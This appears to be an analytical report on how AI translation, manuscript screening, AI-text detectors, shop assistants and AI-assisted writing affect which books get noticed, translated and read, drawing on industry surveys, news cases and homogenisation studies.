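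AI translation could affect which books get noticed, because translators also act as scouts. An editor in New York who can't read Armenian may hear of an Armenian novel only when a translator pitches it. Few literary translators earn a living from translation alone, and some depend on commercial translation, which AI is taking over faster than literary work. If these translators quit, publishers will have cheaper translations but fewer people to tell them which Armenian novels are worth translating.

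AI could also speed up translation. Publishers Weekly's *The State of Sales for English-Language Editions in Europe* describes how books in English have taken sales from local translations, partly because the English edition often comes out first. A Dutch publisher that had its translation ready the day the English edition came out might win back some of those readers. Translations from English would then rise in the statistics even though Dutch readers were buying fewer books in English.

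### AI translation products and publishers' trials

Amazon launched Kindle Translate on 6 November 2025. At first it translated between English and Spanish and from German into English, according to PPC Land's *Amazon launches Kindle Translate for independent authors*. An intermediate version of Amazon's *Kindle Translate Languages* also lists French and translation from English into German. Amazon's announcement (2025), updated on 30 June 2026, adds Italian and Portuguese.

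Every language pair in Amazon's translation service still includes English, so the service offers ten of the 30 possible directions among its six languages. An Italian novelist can use it to reach readers of English but can't translate directly into Portuguese. Amazon does not accept books in Japanese, despite the popularity of Japanese works in Europe. Kovač and colleagues expected the focus on large languages to widen the gap between dominant and peripheral ones, and the languages added since launch don't change that concern much.

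Amazon reports that thousands of authors have used Kindle Translate, that customers have read millions of pages, and that the translations average more than four stars. It doesn't report the number of titles or sales. Ten million pages, for example, would equal about 33,000 complete readings of a 300-page novel, or fewer than seven per author if 5,000 authors took part. The ratings come from people who chose to read a book labelled as a Kindle Translate title, so they don't show how other readers would respond.

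HarperCollins France has tested AI translation on Harlequin romances. In a statement of 15 December 2025, the French literary translators' association ATLF (2025) and the collective En chair et en os said that Harlequin had telephoned several dozen regular freelance translators to end their collaboration. They said that an agency, Fluent Planet, would run the texts through translation software and hire freelancers to correct the output. In Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026), the publisher instead described the project as tests with experienced translators who use AI for part of their work, and said that no Harlequin series had relied on machine translation alone. It also cited falling sales and its wish to keep Azur series books at €4.99. The project therefore seems to be a cheaper way to translate the kind of books Harlequin already translated, rather than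 a way to reach new authors.

In November 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning announced that it would use AI to help translate fewer than ten Dutch novels into English. Publishers Weekly's *Dutch Publisher's AI Translation Plan Sparks Industry Concern* reports that all were commercial fiction whose English rights the company had not sold and did not expect to sell. Authors had to give permission, and the plan included one round of editing. The company does not appear to have published any results.

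| Project | Direction | Type of book | Scale made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindle Translate | Between English and five other European languages | Self-published e-books | Thousands of authors |
| HarperCollins France | Into French | Romance | None |
| Veen Bosch & Keuning | Dutch into English | Commercial fiction | Fewer than 10 titles |
| GlobeScribe | Five languages | Fiction, mainly older titles | Several hundred translations |
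| Ailaysa | Several, including Tamil and Yoruba | Various | More than 200 books |

GlobeScribe's co-founder Fred Freeman says that the five largest English-language publishers are testing AI translation without publicizing it. He has a commercial interest in making AI translation sound widespread, but if he is right, the publicly known examples may not represent what the industry is doing.

### Whether cheap translation helps neglected literatures

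One argument for AI translation is that an imperfect translation is better than none. Richard Sarnoff of KKR, the investment firm that owns Simon & Schuster, made this argument about audiobooks. If AI voices were the only affordable way to publish a book in twelve Indian dialects, Sarnoff said, the question would be "do you want it out there, or not?" The same reasoning applies to the Dutch novels, which probably would not have been translated into English otherwise, but not to the Harlequin romances, which already had human translators.

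The opposite prediction is that publishers will use cheap translation to publish more of what already sells. Heilbron notes that publishers seeking quick commercial success translate almost exclusively from English, while those with literary aims choose from many languages. Romance and other commercial fiction are among the first uses of AI translation, so the new translations could be mainly from English. Freeman also describes the potential market in terms of English-language books, noting that 98% of them are never translated.

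Ailaysa comes closest to serving neglected languages, since it works in Tamil, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. But the one title Publishers Weekly names is *Shimmer, Don't Shake*, an English-language book by Nadim Sadek. Translating it into Yoruba gives Yoruba speakers more to read, but it doesn't bring a Yoruba novel to readers elsewhere. The argument that AI translation widens access covers both directions, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

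Some AI translation projects bring books into English. Besides the Dutch trial, the academic publisher Taylor & Francis announced in March 2025 that it would use AI to translate books into English from more than 30 languages. Two of the three translation directions Kindle Translate offered at launch were also into English. But authors may use some directions far more than others, and Amazon has not said how many books are translated in each.

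Both predictions could come true at once. Suppose publishers bring out 1,000 translations a year, of which 600 come from English, 390 from other large languages and 10 from neglected ones. AI then adds another 1,000, of which 850 come from English, 130 from other large languages and 20 from neglected ones. The number of translations from neglected languages triples, while English's share rises from 60% to 72.5%. If only five of the added books came from neglected languages, the number from those languages would still grow by half, but their share would fall from 1% to 0.75%.

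To decide between the predictions, researchers would need yearly counts of titles for each pair of languages, with AI and human translations listed separately. They would also need to know how many AI translations replaced human ones and how many people read the results. Counts of direct translations between small languages would be particularly useful, because a rise from almost nothing would show that AI was weakening English's role as a pivot language.

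National statistics are currently too patchy to show whether Kindle Translate has increased the number of translated books, and they may miss many self-published e-books. Amazon labels Kindle Translate titles, so outsiders could at least count them by language. They could also compare languages, because authors could translate English books into Spanish from November 2025 but into Italian only after the June 2026 expansion. If the number of translated e-books grew faster in Spanish than in Italian between those dates, the service would be a likely cause. Sales figures would have to come from Amazon.

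More translations would not guarantee more readers. Chad Post, who compiles a database of translations into English, told PEN America that even many books translated from French go unnoticed in the United States. The Commission's discoverability study found that missing translations are one reason books from other EU countries do poorly in European online shops. They are not the only one. A new Yoruba novel translated into English would also be at a disadvantage with chatbots, which mostly name American and British authors.

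### What machine translation does to style

If AI leads to more books being translated, the translations may also sound more alike. Earlier studies found that machine translation favoured common words over rare ones, and that human editing only partly removed this effect. Researchers call the typical style of corrected machine output "post-editese", which *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) describes as distinct from both raw machine output and human translation. In projects like Harlequin's, a skilled editor may remove the mistakes and still leave much of the software's wording.

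*Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) compared how human and machine translations of novels express feelings and opinions. The human versions consistently used a wider range of words for them than the machine versions did. The difference was clearest in epistemic words, which express knowledge, belief or doubt. The human translation of one novel varied these words slightly more than the original did. Someone reading only the machine version might find the characters' doubts more uniform than the author wrote them.

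Newer systems do better on some measures. In *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026) had four systems translate 1,000 sentences each of English news, literature and poetry into Dutch. A simple measure of variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The phrase "the sea, the sea" has two different words out of four, so it scores 0.5. Because this ratio falls as a text gets longer, the table uses a related measure called MTLD, the average number of words before repetition pushes the ratio below a set level. A higher MTLD means more variety.

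| Dutch text | News | Literature | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 103.2 | 131.4 | 182.6 |
| mBART, an older translation system | 97.2 | 117.0 | 122.8 |
| Jamba 1.5 | 103.9 | 127.0 | 152.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.8 | 127.6 | 159.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 104.2 | 132.5 | 162.4 |

In literature, the three newer models came close to the human score, and DeepSeek slightly exceeded it. They also came close in news, though people scored slightly higher on most other measures there. All four systems did much worse in poetry.

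The comparison for poetry is not quite fair, however, because the human texts were original Dutch poems, while the systems worked from English translations of them. Some of the variety may already have been lost in the English versions, and a human translating them back into Dutch might also have scored below the poet.

A varied vocabulary doesn't make a good translation. On automatic measures of quality, GPT-4o ranked first in literature and DeepSeek third, although DeepSeek's vocabulary was the most varied. A translator can also score well on variety by using different words where the author repeated one on purpose.

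Shterionov and colleagues also tested how similar the systems' translations were to one another. Software for identifying the source of each sentence generally recognized human Dutch most easily, and it confused the three newer models with one another more often than with mBART. A second test, which sorted sentences into groups, gives little support for this pattern, because human and machine sentences fell into nearly the same groups.

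As with critics, replacing many translators with a few similar models could reduce variety across translated books, even if each translation had as rich a vocabulary as a human one. Most studies can't detect this because they compare one machine text with one human text. A better test would compare many novels, each translated by a different person, with one model's translations of the same novels.

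Changing the prompt has a limited effect on AI literary translation. *Optimising ChatGPT for creativity in literary translation* (2025) tested ChatGPT's translations of Kurt Vonnegut's story "2BR02B" into Chinese, Dutch, Catalan and Spanish, using different instructions, temperatures and lengths of text. Researchers marked each version's creative departures from the original and its mistakes by hand. According to Shterionov and colleagues, even the "creative" versions were less creative and varied less in style than human translations.

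### What readers notice

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) tested whether readers notice such differences. It compared professional English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions produced by a multi-step language-model system. Readers found the AI versions reasonable and couldn't reliably identify them as AI. They leaned towards the human versions when reading longer excerpts for the overall experience, and clearly preferred them when comparing passages closely. Their preferences depended more on the book than on its original language. Automatic quality measures scored the AI versions higher, so a publisher that relied on them would often have picked the version readers liked less.

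Readers in the study often preferred whichever version they believed a person had written. Amazon's labels could therefore put people off a translation they would have enjoyed if they hadn't known how it was made. The study had only 15 readers, two for each book, and they read openings of about 8,000 words. A flat style may bother people more over 400 pages, and a model may translate a joke or nickname inconsistently when it returns near the end.

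French, Polish and Japanese have plenty of text for training models, but Kovač and colleagues tested a much harder pair, Slovenian and Zulu, which have no dictionaries or direct human translations between them. They used a ChatGPT-4 account in Ljubljana to translate a Slovenian text into Zulu, and another in Pretoria to translate it back into Slovenian and into English. Short technical sentences kept their meaning fairly well, but literary passages lost details and changed meaning. ChatGPT-4 translated a Slovenian poem adequately when it went straight into English, but after passing through Zulu the poem became what they called "a new poem", without its cultural and political subtext.

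The experiment was small and used a model that is now old. It also can't show whether the damage happened in the translation into Zulu or out of it, so a Zulu reader might have seen a better poem than the final English version suggests. Human translators who passed a poem through a third language would lose something too. Publishers also normally use English as the intermediate language, and models handle English far better than Zulu. A more useful test for the European market would be to translate Slovenian poems into Bulgarian both directly and through English, and ask Bulgarian readers to compare the results with a human translation.

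## Early use in publishing, criticism and libraries

As of 2026, publishers mostly use AI for office work and marketing. Some editors have asked chatbots to summarize manuscripts, and at least one large publisher runs manuscripts through software that estimates whether AI wrote them. There is little public evidence that anyone lets a model decide which novels to buy.

### What the industry surveys measure

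The Book Industry Study Group (BISG), a US trade body, surveys the book trade each year with BookNet Canada. BISG's *AI in Publishing 2026* (2026) reports that 63% of 771 respondents said their organization used AI, up from 48% in 2025. The share who used it themselves fell to 38%, from 46% in the 2025 survey (BookNet Canada, *Results from the AI use across the North American book industry survey*, 2026). The 2025 survey had 559 responses, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of both changes.

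Use varies greatly with the size and type of employer, according to *KI im Buchmarkt 2026* (2026), an account of the same survey by the German blog Literatur & Technologie.

| Type of organization | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| More than 100 employees | 88% |
| 51 to 100 employees | 64% |
| 2 to 10 employees | About 42% |
| Libraries | 71% |
| Publishers | 61% |
| Independent bookshops | 11% |

Many independent bookshops said they rejected AI to protect human values and their relationships with customers. As a result, local booksellers still make most of their personal recommendations without AI.

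The blog lists administration (56% of organizations) and marketing (54%) as the main uses of AI, and describes manuscripts and editing as off limits. It also gives a figure of 46% for individuals using AI for administration, which must be a percentage of those who use AI, since only 38% of individuals use it at all. If the figures for organizations are also percentages of AI users, about 35% of all organizations use AI for administration and 34% for marketing.

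German publishers seem more willing to use AI on texts. In *Die Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in Buchverlagen* (2026), a survey of 196 people by the Börsenverein, the German book trade association, 69% reported using AI to create or edit content. But that category combines proofreading, plagiarism checks and new audio formats, so it doesn't show how many editors use AI to judge the quality of manuscripts. According to the blog, the association's 49% figure for marketing includes publishers that only plan to use AI. The 69% figure may include them too.

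### How editors use AI on manuscripts

In spring 2026 the British trade magazine The Bookseller reported that editors were uploading confidential manuscripts to ChatGPT for summaries (*Author Editor Relationships in the Age of AI*, 2026). Much of the public evidence comes from Gordon Wise, an agent at Curtis Brown. AI Humanist's *Please Understand Whatever You Feed to AI You Publish in AI* quotes Wise as saying that conversations at the London Book Fair suggested the practice was widespread. The newsletter says that editors do this "routinely", a stronger claim than one agent's impression from a trade fair can support.

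This may still be consistent with the North American survey. Editors who upload manuscripts without permission have good reason not to mention it, and 57% of the individual AI users in the survey worked with publicly available tools such as ChatGPT or Claude.

The editors reportedly wanted plot summaries and comparisons with other books on the market. Publishers have long used comparable titles to estimate sales, so using a model for the comparisons automates an old practice. Both uses could favour manuscripts that resemble known successes. A plot summary leaves out most of what distinguishes two novels with similar stories, and a model will probably compare a manuscript with famous books more often than with obscure ones. Nobody has measured whether these uses change what editors buy, and models' scores for individual texts are unreliable.

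Publishers disclose little about their use of AI. Publishers Weekly's *The Publishing Workshops Taking a Red Pen to AI* (2025) says Penguin Random House gave its employees an internal ChatGPT tool in April 2024. It also quotes Rachel Noorda, a professor of publishing, who believes companies use AI more than they say. When a writer for the New Statesman (2026) asked publishers about AI after a scandal over a novel, none would answer.

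Zona Motel's *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI* quotes a clause in recent contracts from the US publisher Knopf that allows AI tools to index a book and generate search terms and book club questions. Search terms affect whether people find a novel, and book club questions affect how they discuss it, so generating them is gatekeeping in a broad sense, even though it doesn't involve choosing manuscripts.

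There are no good figures on how many publishers use AI sales forecasts. BISG's *AI Working Group* (2026) lists better forecasts among the uses of AI but doesn't give the number of publishers that rely on them. Vendors' numbers warrant particular caution. The head of Shimmr AI, an advertising company, told Fortune (2024) that more than 120 publishers had signed up within six months. A sign-up could mean a single trial, and it doesn't show whether the advertisements sold any books.

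Literary magazines and prizes have mainly encountered AI in the entries they receive. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023 because it was receiving too many stories written by chatbots. No major literary prize has publicly said that it uses a model to choose its shortlist.

### Software that looks for AI-written text

AI detectors estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. They can now stop a novel from reaching readers, even though they don't judge its quality. In November 2026 a London agent withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, and dropped its author. According to the publishing analyst Jane Friedman's *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026), a UK publisher, reportedly Penguin Random House's Cornerstone, had run the manuscript through the detector Pangram.

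The author denies using AI. She showed her agent eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but the agent wrote to colleagues that a "significant question-mark" remained. Kathleen Schmidt, who comments on publishing, reposted the letter and says that two other detectors did not flag the novel. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals being undone included a two-book sale in Germany and offers in the Netherlands and Italy.

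One company's scan thus affected a book's prospects in several countries. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written novels, and an agent offers such a novel to 14 publishers. If each publisher uses a different detector and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags the novel is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. If all 14 use the same detector, the chance is only 1%, but a novel flagged by one publisher is flagged by all of them. Bommasani and colleagues described this danger in systems that share a model. If one flag is enough to deter the other publishers, however, using different detectors is worse for the author.

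Pangram's actual error rate may be far lower. Its chief executive says several outside studies have confirmed its high accuracy, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Even so, an author cannot easily disprove a false result. Friedman argues that drafts prove little, because a writer can use AI at every stage of revision.

The outcome also depends on who gets checked. In *The $2.5 Million Question*, the agent Niumata warns that policies driven by fear can get the wrong author's deal cancelled while a book written with AI gets through because nobody scanned it. Most agents probably do not scan everything. *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?* (McKean, 2026), a column by another agent, is subtitled "We have so many better things to do."

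Detectors could also treat some groups of writers worse than others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Pangram was not among them, and detectors have changed since, so the result is a reason to test current products on novelists who write in a second language. In July 2026, a US deal worth more than $2 million for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, by the Nigerian-born novelist Jerry Falade, collapsed after his agents raised concerns about AI. Falade says he used AI only for research and that the cancellation was racially motivated, according to The Week's *When bots write books* (2026).

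### AI summaries and assistants in online shops

Amazon introduced AI summaries of customer reviews in August 2023. A short paragraph on a product's page describes what reviewers often mention, such as pacing, characters and readability for books. Customers can select a theme to see the reviews that mention it.

Summarizing reviews by frequency favours common reactions. Suppose 120 of 200 reviewers praise a novel's pace, 60 complain about its length and three say it misrepresents the Bengali village where it is set. The summary will probably mention only pace and length. Those three readers may be the only ones who know such a village, but a customer would have to read the individual reviews to find their objection.

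Bloomberg reported in 2023 that some of Amazon's summaries made customers' opinions look more negative than they were by giving too much weight to complaints that few customers had made. The models in Wu and colleagues' test, which had no customer reviews to summarize, erred towards praise instead.

Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus answers questions and suggests products. Amazon says it draws on the shop's catalogue, customer reviews and the web, so it has more information about books with many reviews. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025 that customers who used Rufus were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Those customers may have been more likely to buy anyway. Someone who asks which edition of *Middlemarch* has the best notes, for example, has probably already decided to buy one. A randomized trial could show how much of the difference Rufus caused, but Jassy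 gave no such result and no separate figure for books. The effect of the review summaries on book sales and ratings is also unknown outside the company.

Other tools explain works to people who are already reading or watching them. In December 2025 Amazon added Ask This Book to its Kindle app in the United States. Readers can ask about a character or plot point, and the answers are meant to cover only what they have read so far. Publishers Lunch, a trade newsletter, reported that authors and publishers could not opt out. The same month, Amazon withdrew an AI video recap of the television series *Fallout* that placed scenes from 2077 in the 1950s. Viewers who knew the series noticed the error, but people who watch a recap because they have forgotten the plot are less likely to notice it.

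### Cases in which AI output replaced a judgement

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, only five of which existed. King Features, a Hearst company, had supplied the list as part of a magazine supplement that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The freelance writer who compiled it told 404 Media and NPR that he had used AI and had not checked the results. Neither King Features nor the newspapers caught the mistake before publication, and the Sun-Times said its newsroom had not produced the section.

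The list credited the invented novels to well-known living writers such as Isabel Allende, Percival Everett and Min Jin Lee. The real books included *Atonement* and Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*. Even if all 15 books had existed, the list would have introduced readers to few unfamiliar authors.

School officials in Mason City, Iowa, used ChatGPT in 2023 to help comply with a new state law that barred school libraries from holding books with descriptions of sex acts. The assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, started from lists of books often challenged elsewhere, then asked ChatGPT whether each contained a description or depiction of a sex act. The district removed 19 titles from its libraries, including *Beloved*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Friday Night Lights*. Exman told *Popular Science* that reading every book was not feasible, so ChatGPT's answers apparently went largely unchecked.

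When the magazine asked about the same 19 books, ChatGPT classed only four as having explicit or sexual content. The magazine worded its question differently, so the two sets of answers don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that a school's wording could determine whether students can borrow *Beloved*.

In the largest case, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025 from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which supports research, museums and documentaries. According to filings in a lawsuit by scholarly associations, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office, pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT. They asked whether each grant related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), without defining the term, and told it to answer yes or no with a brief explanation.

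The New York Times reported that ChatGPT answered "yes" for a documentary about Jewish women in slave labour during the Holocaust. Because the question included the words "at all", nearly any project about a particular group of people could qualify. The endowment's acting head, who had relevant knowledge, reportedly looked at the list and considered many of the projects harmless, but left the decision to the two employees, and the grants were still cancelled.

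Organizers of the 2025 World Science Fiction Convention in Seattle asked ChatGPT to search for scandals, such as harassment or racism, involving each of more than 1,300 potential speakers. By their account, volunteers then reviewed the results. The organizers said they had not used AI for the Hugo Awards, which the convention presents, but three officials responsible for the awards resigned. After protests, the organizers repeated the vetting without AI.

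In 2026 The New York Times stopped working with a freelance critic who had used AI for a book review. The Guardian reported that the review echoed parts of The Guardian's own review of the same novel. Readers of both newspapers got some of the same judgements from two critics who appeared to be independent. The University of Melbourne essay *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* argues that a critic's emotional and intellectual engagement is essential to the role and can't be outsourced.

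### What a handful of cases can show

In most of these cases, the model helped judge work without examining it. Officials gave ChatGPT book titles in Iowa, short descriptions in Washington and people's names in Seattle. They used it as a quick source of information from other people, so even a model that excelled at close reading would not have helped them much.

The cases don't show how common such decisions are. Journalists learned of them because something went wrong, someone resigned, or a court forced the release of documents. Uses that caused no trouble, such as a librarian finding good Yoruba novels with a chatbot and checking every title, would not have made the news.

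These cases also lack a comparison with what people would have done without AI. PEN America counted more than 3,600 book bans in Iowa's public schools in the 2023–24 school year. Mason City's 19 titles are few by comparison, and the state law would have led to removals without ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have changed which books the district chose, and it made the task quick enough for one official to handle. In the humanities case, too, people had decided to cancel grants before they consulted the software.

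### Reasons for adopting AI, and objections

Publishers use AI mainly because they lack time. In the BISG survey, 72% of people who used AI at work said it made them more efficient, although 28% said corrections cancelled out the benefit. Jane Friedman's *Authors Guild Adds a New AI Clause to Their Model Contract* points out that sales and publicity staff can't read every book their company handles. A summary at least tells them something about a novel they would otherwise know only from its jacket. Fortune also describes a hope that AI marketing could find new readers for forgotten older books. If it worked, people would notice a wider range of books, but nobody has published results that test this.

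In companies with more than 100 employees, management promoted the adoption of AI in 61% of cases and individual teams in 10%. *It's Getting Harder to Spot AI in Contemporary Publishing*, an article in the online magazine Literary Hub, calls the problem a labour issue. It argues that corporations cut staff, overwork the remaining editors and then rely on technology in place of expertise. On this view, publishers should have paid people for the time that AI saves.

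Authors object most strongly to the use of their work without permission. The Authors Guild (2026), which represents US writers, warned in April that uploading a manuscript to an AI tool may violate copyright or privacy. *AG Recommends New Contract Language on Uploading Manuscripts to AI Tools* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that the Guild proposed a contract clause to stop publishers from putting a book into "consumer-facing AI systems" for summaries, assessments or marketing copy without written permission. The clause would not stop an editor from assessing the same manuscript with a private company tool, so it protects the text better than it protects the author's chance of being read by a person.

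In an open letter in June 2025, more than 70 authors asked publishers not to replace staff with AI, wholly or partly, and never to release books "created by machines". A petition in support gathered over 1,100 signatures within a day, according to Michigan Public (2025). The critic Maris Kreizman sees a double standard in how publishers treat copyright. In Literary Hub's *Why Are Publishers Suing Big Tech With One Hand and Embracing AI* (2026), Kreizman recalls spending about $50,000 on picture rights for a first book because Macmillan's lawyers would not allow screenshots from television programmes.

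Publishers and authors both worry about the number of books containing AI-generated text. The Week cites research by the National Bureau of Economic Research that found such text in about half of the 2025 books on sale at Amazon, compared with 23% two years earlier. As these books become more common, publishers and shops will increasingly want software to sort them, and unknown writers may find it harder to get a person to read their work.

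In the BISG survey, 71% of libraries use AI. Many librarians have also had to explain to readers that a book or article cited by a chatbot doesn't exist. The Library of Virginia estimated in 2025 that about 15% of the reference questions it received by email came from chatbots, according to Scientific American. Some public libraries have paid for AI-generated e-books without choosing them, because the lending service Hoopla offers its whole catalogue to their readers and charges the library for each loan.

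## Early use in teaching literature and writing

Schools bring canons to people who never read book reviews. A teacher picks one novel for thirty students, who learn from their marks which remarks about it count as good. As John Guillory argued, this training in how to read can matter as much as the list of titles.

The American critic Stanley Fish used the term "interpretive community" for a group that shares such habits of reading. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that the conventions of these communities can exclude some voices and make assumptions seem natural. One teacher may give top marks to an essay that treats *Jane Eyre* as a story of moral growth, while another expects it to discuss the Caribbean fortune behind Rochester's first marriage. If the same few language models help with writing, marking and lesson planning in many schools, these differences between classrooms could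 shrink.

Several experiments have measured how AI changes what people write. Its effect on taste and interpretation is a separate question, because AI can change an essay about a book without changing what the writer thinks of the book.

### Stories and essays written with AI

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included a story's chances with a publisher, by 9.0%. The gains were mainly among writers who had scored low on a short creativity test.

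The stories written with access to AI were also slightly more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the others in its group, and access to five made it 0.72 points more similar. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, describe these increases as rises of 10.7% and 8.9% in the similarity scores, but those percentages are the increases divided by the 8.1-point range of scores among people who wrote alone.

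*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), an earlier study, linked tuning to more similar writing. People wrote essays on ten topics alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than the others, which fits the later evidence on AI book reviews and poems. Companies have long since replaced the models in both experiments, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

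It also matters how much of the creative work people hand over to AI. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) compared several ways of dividing the work on a story between people and AI. GPT-4o sorted the stories into nine genres, and the researchers measured how similar they were in genre. Average similarity was 0.53 when people wrote without AI and about 0.59 when AI did most of the creative work. Similarity did not rise measurably when people still took part in finding ideas and outlining. Stories also drew less on personal experience when AI did more, which might concern a writing teacher more than the change in similarity.

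### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some people wrote without AI. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept each one by pressing a key.

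The average similarity between Indian and American texts, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.48 when both groups wrote alone and 0.54 when both had AI suggestions. Software trained to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a text was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5% for texts written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, little better than always guessing "Indian". The emails didn't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's nationality, so AI had probably changed the style as well as the subject matter.

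The suggestions also changed some of the content. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described worship and other rituals, while texts written with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi, but three of the 36 who received suggestions did. These numbers are too small to show that anyone's preferences had changed.

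The evidence that writing became more alike is stronger than the evidence that it became more Western. AI moved Indian writing toward the Americans' unaided style more than it moved American writing toward the Indians', but both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations). Indians also took more of their text from the suggestions (53%, compared with 42% for Americans), which could explain part of the difference. The Americans' texts became more like one another by about as much as the Indians' did. The statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts by the same 118 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

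Autocomplete may have a stronger effect than a chatbot, because it offers words before the writer has finished a thought. Users also can't tell it where they come from or what kind of help they want.

### Ways to keep writing varied

Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study were so alike because all the AI ideas came from the same kind of prompt. They had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the voices of ten invented personas, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average similarity was 87.4 between plots by the same persona and 82.9 between plots by different personas. When they ran the original prompt 30 times, the plots scored 91.0. People who had access to the persona plots then wrote stories that were as varied, as a set, as those written by people without AI.

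The comparison with the original prompt probably overstates the personas' advantage somewhat. The original prompt was run on the older GPT-4, and each persona listed its plots in a single response, which makes it easier for a model to avoid repeating itself. But the final stories still show that convergence isn't inevitable when people write with AI.

Using a second AI assistant may also help preserve the variety of writers' ideas. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested this with 247 people in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, using essay questions from The New York Times, such as what students should learn at school. AI help improved the essays, and two assistants with different roles preserved more variety than a single general one. The two assistants were different models, so the result doesn't show whether the second model or the division of roles made the difference.

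The wording of a request can matter too. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 student essays in response to three prompts, and GPT-5 scored the originals and the rewrites. The table shows the change in variance, a measure of how spread out the scores were. A negative figure means the scores became more alike.

| Feature scored | "Improve" the essay | Strengthen its argument | Rewrite it freely |
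|---|---|---|---|
| Links between ideas | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

A vague request made the essays more alike in depth of argument, while a request for a stronger structure and counterarguments made them differ more. After the vague request, the third of essays with the weakest links between ideas scored 4.07 out of 5 for those links, and the strongest third scored 4.12. Many teachers would welcome this, since nearly every essay is now coherent.

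No students took part in the rewriting, and a related model scored the essays. The spread of scores also doesn't show whether essays say the same things. Two essays on the US electoral college, one of the study's topics, can both score 4 for coherence while disagreeing on every point.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, examined what happens as more people adopt the same AI. Participants wrote very short stories or suggested why the stars might be disappearing from the sky. When everyone used AI, answers copied from it varied the least. Answers that people produced together with the AI varied more, but still less than those of people working alone. The loss of variety was smaller when people collaborated more closely with the AI, and when the AI drew on a mixture of models or personas.

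Their formula gives the variety of a whole group when a share *x* of its members use AI:

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² *D*ₕ + *x*² *D*ₐ + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*ₕₐ

Here *D*ₕ is the average difference between the texts of two people who work alone, *D*ₐ is the average difference between the texts of two AI users, and *D*ₕₐ is the average difference between the text of a person who works alone and that of an AI user. Suppose *D*ₕ and *D*ₕₐ are both 0.6 and *D*ₐ is 0.3. If half of a class uses AI, variety falls from 0.6 to 0.525. If the other half starts using it too, variety falls to 0.3. Three-quarters of the loss comes in the second step, so a teacher could see little change for some time and then a sharp drop.

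*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) tracked how stories changed over repeated rounds in networks of people, of AI, or of both. The AI-only network started with the most varied stories but lost variety over time, while the mixed network gained variety and ended with the most. Students in most classes write separately, so the result applies better to a writing workshop than to ordinary homework.

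### Application essays before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues warn that AI help with college application essays contributes to a narrower idea of good writing. The largest study, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues), analysed personal statements by 372,793 applicants. After the release of ChatGPT, the essays used a wider range of words, but the ideas within each essay varied less and the essays differed less from one another. Raters still found the newer essays more creative. Moon and colleagues conclude that the more varied vocabulary outweighed the loss of variety in ideas.

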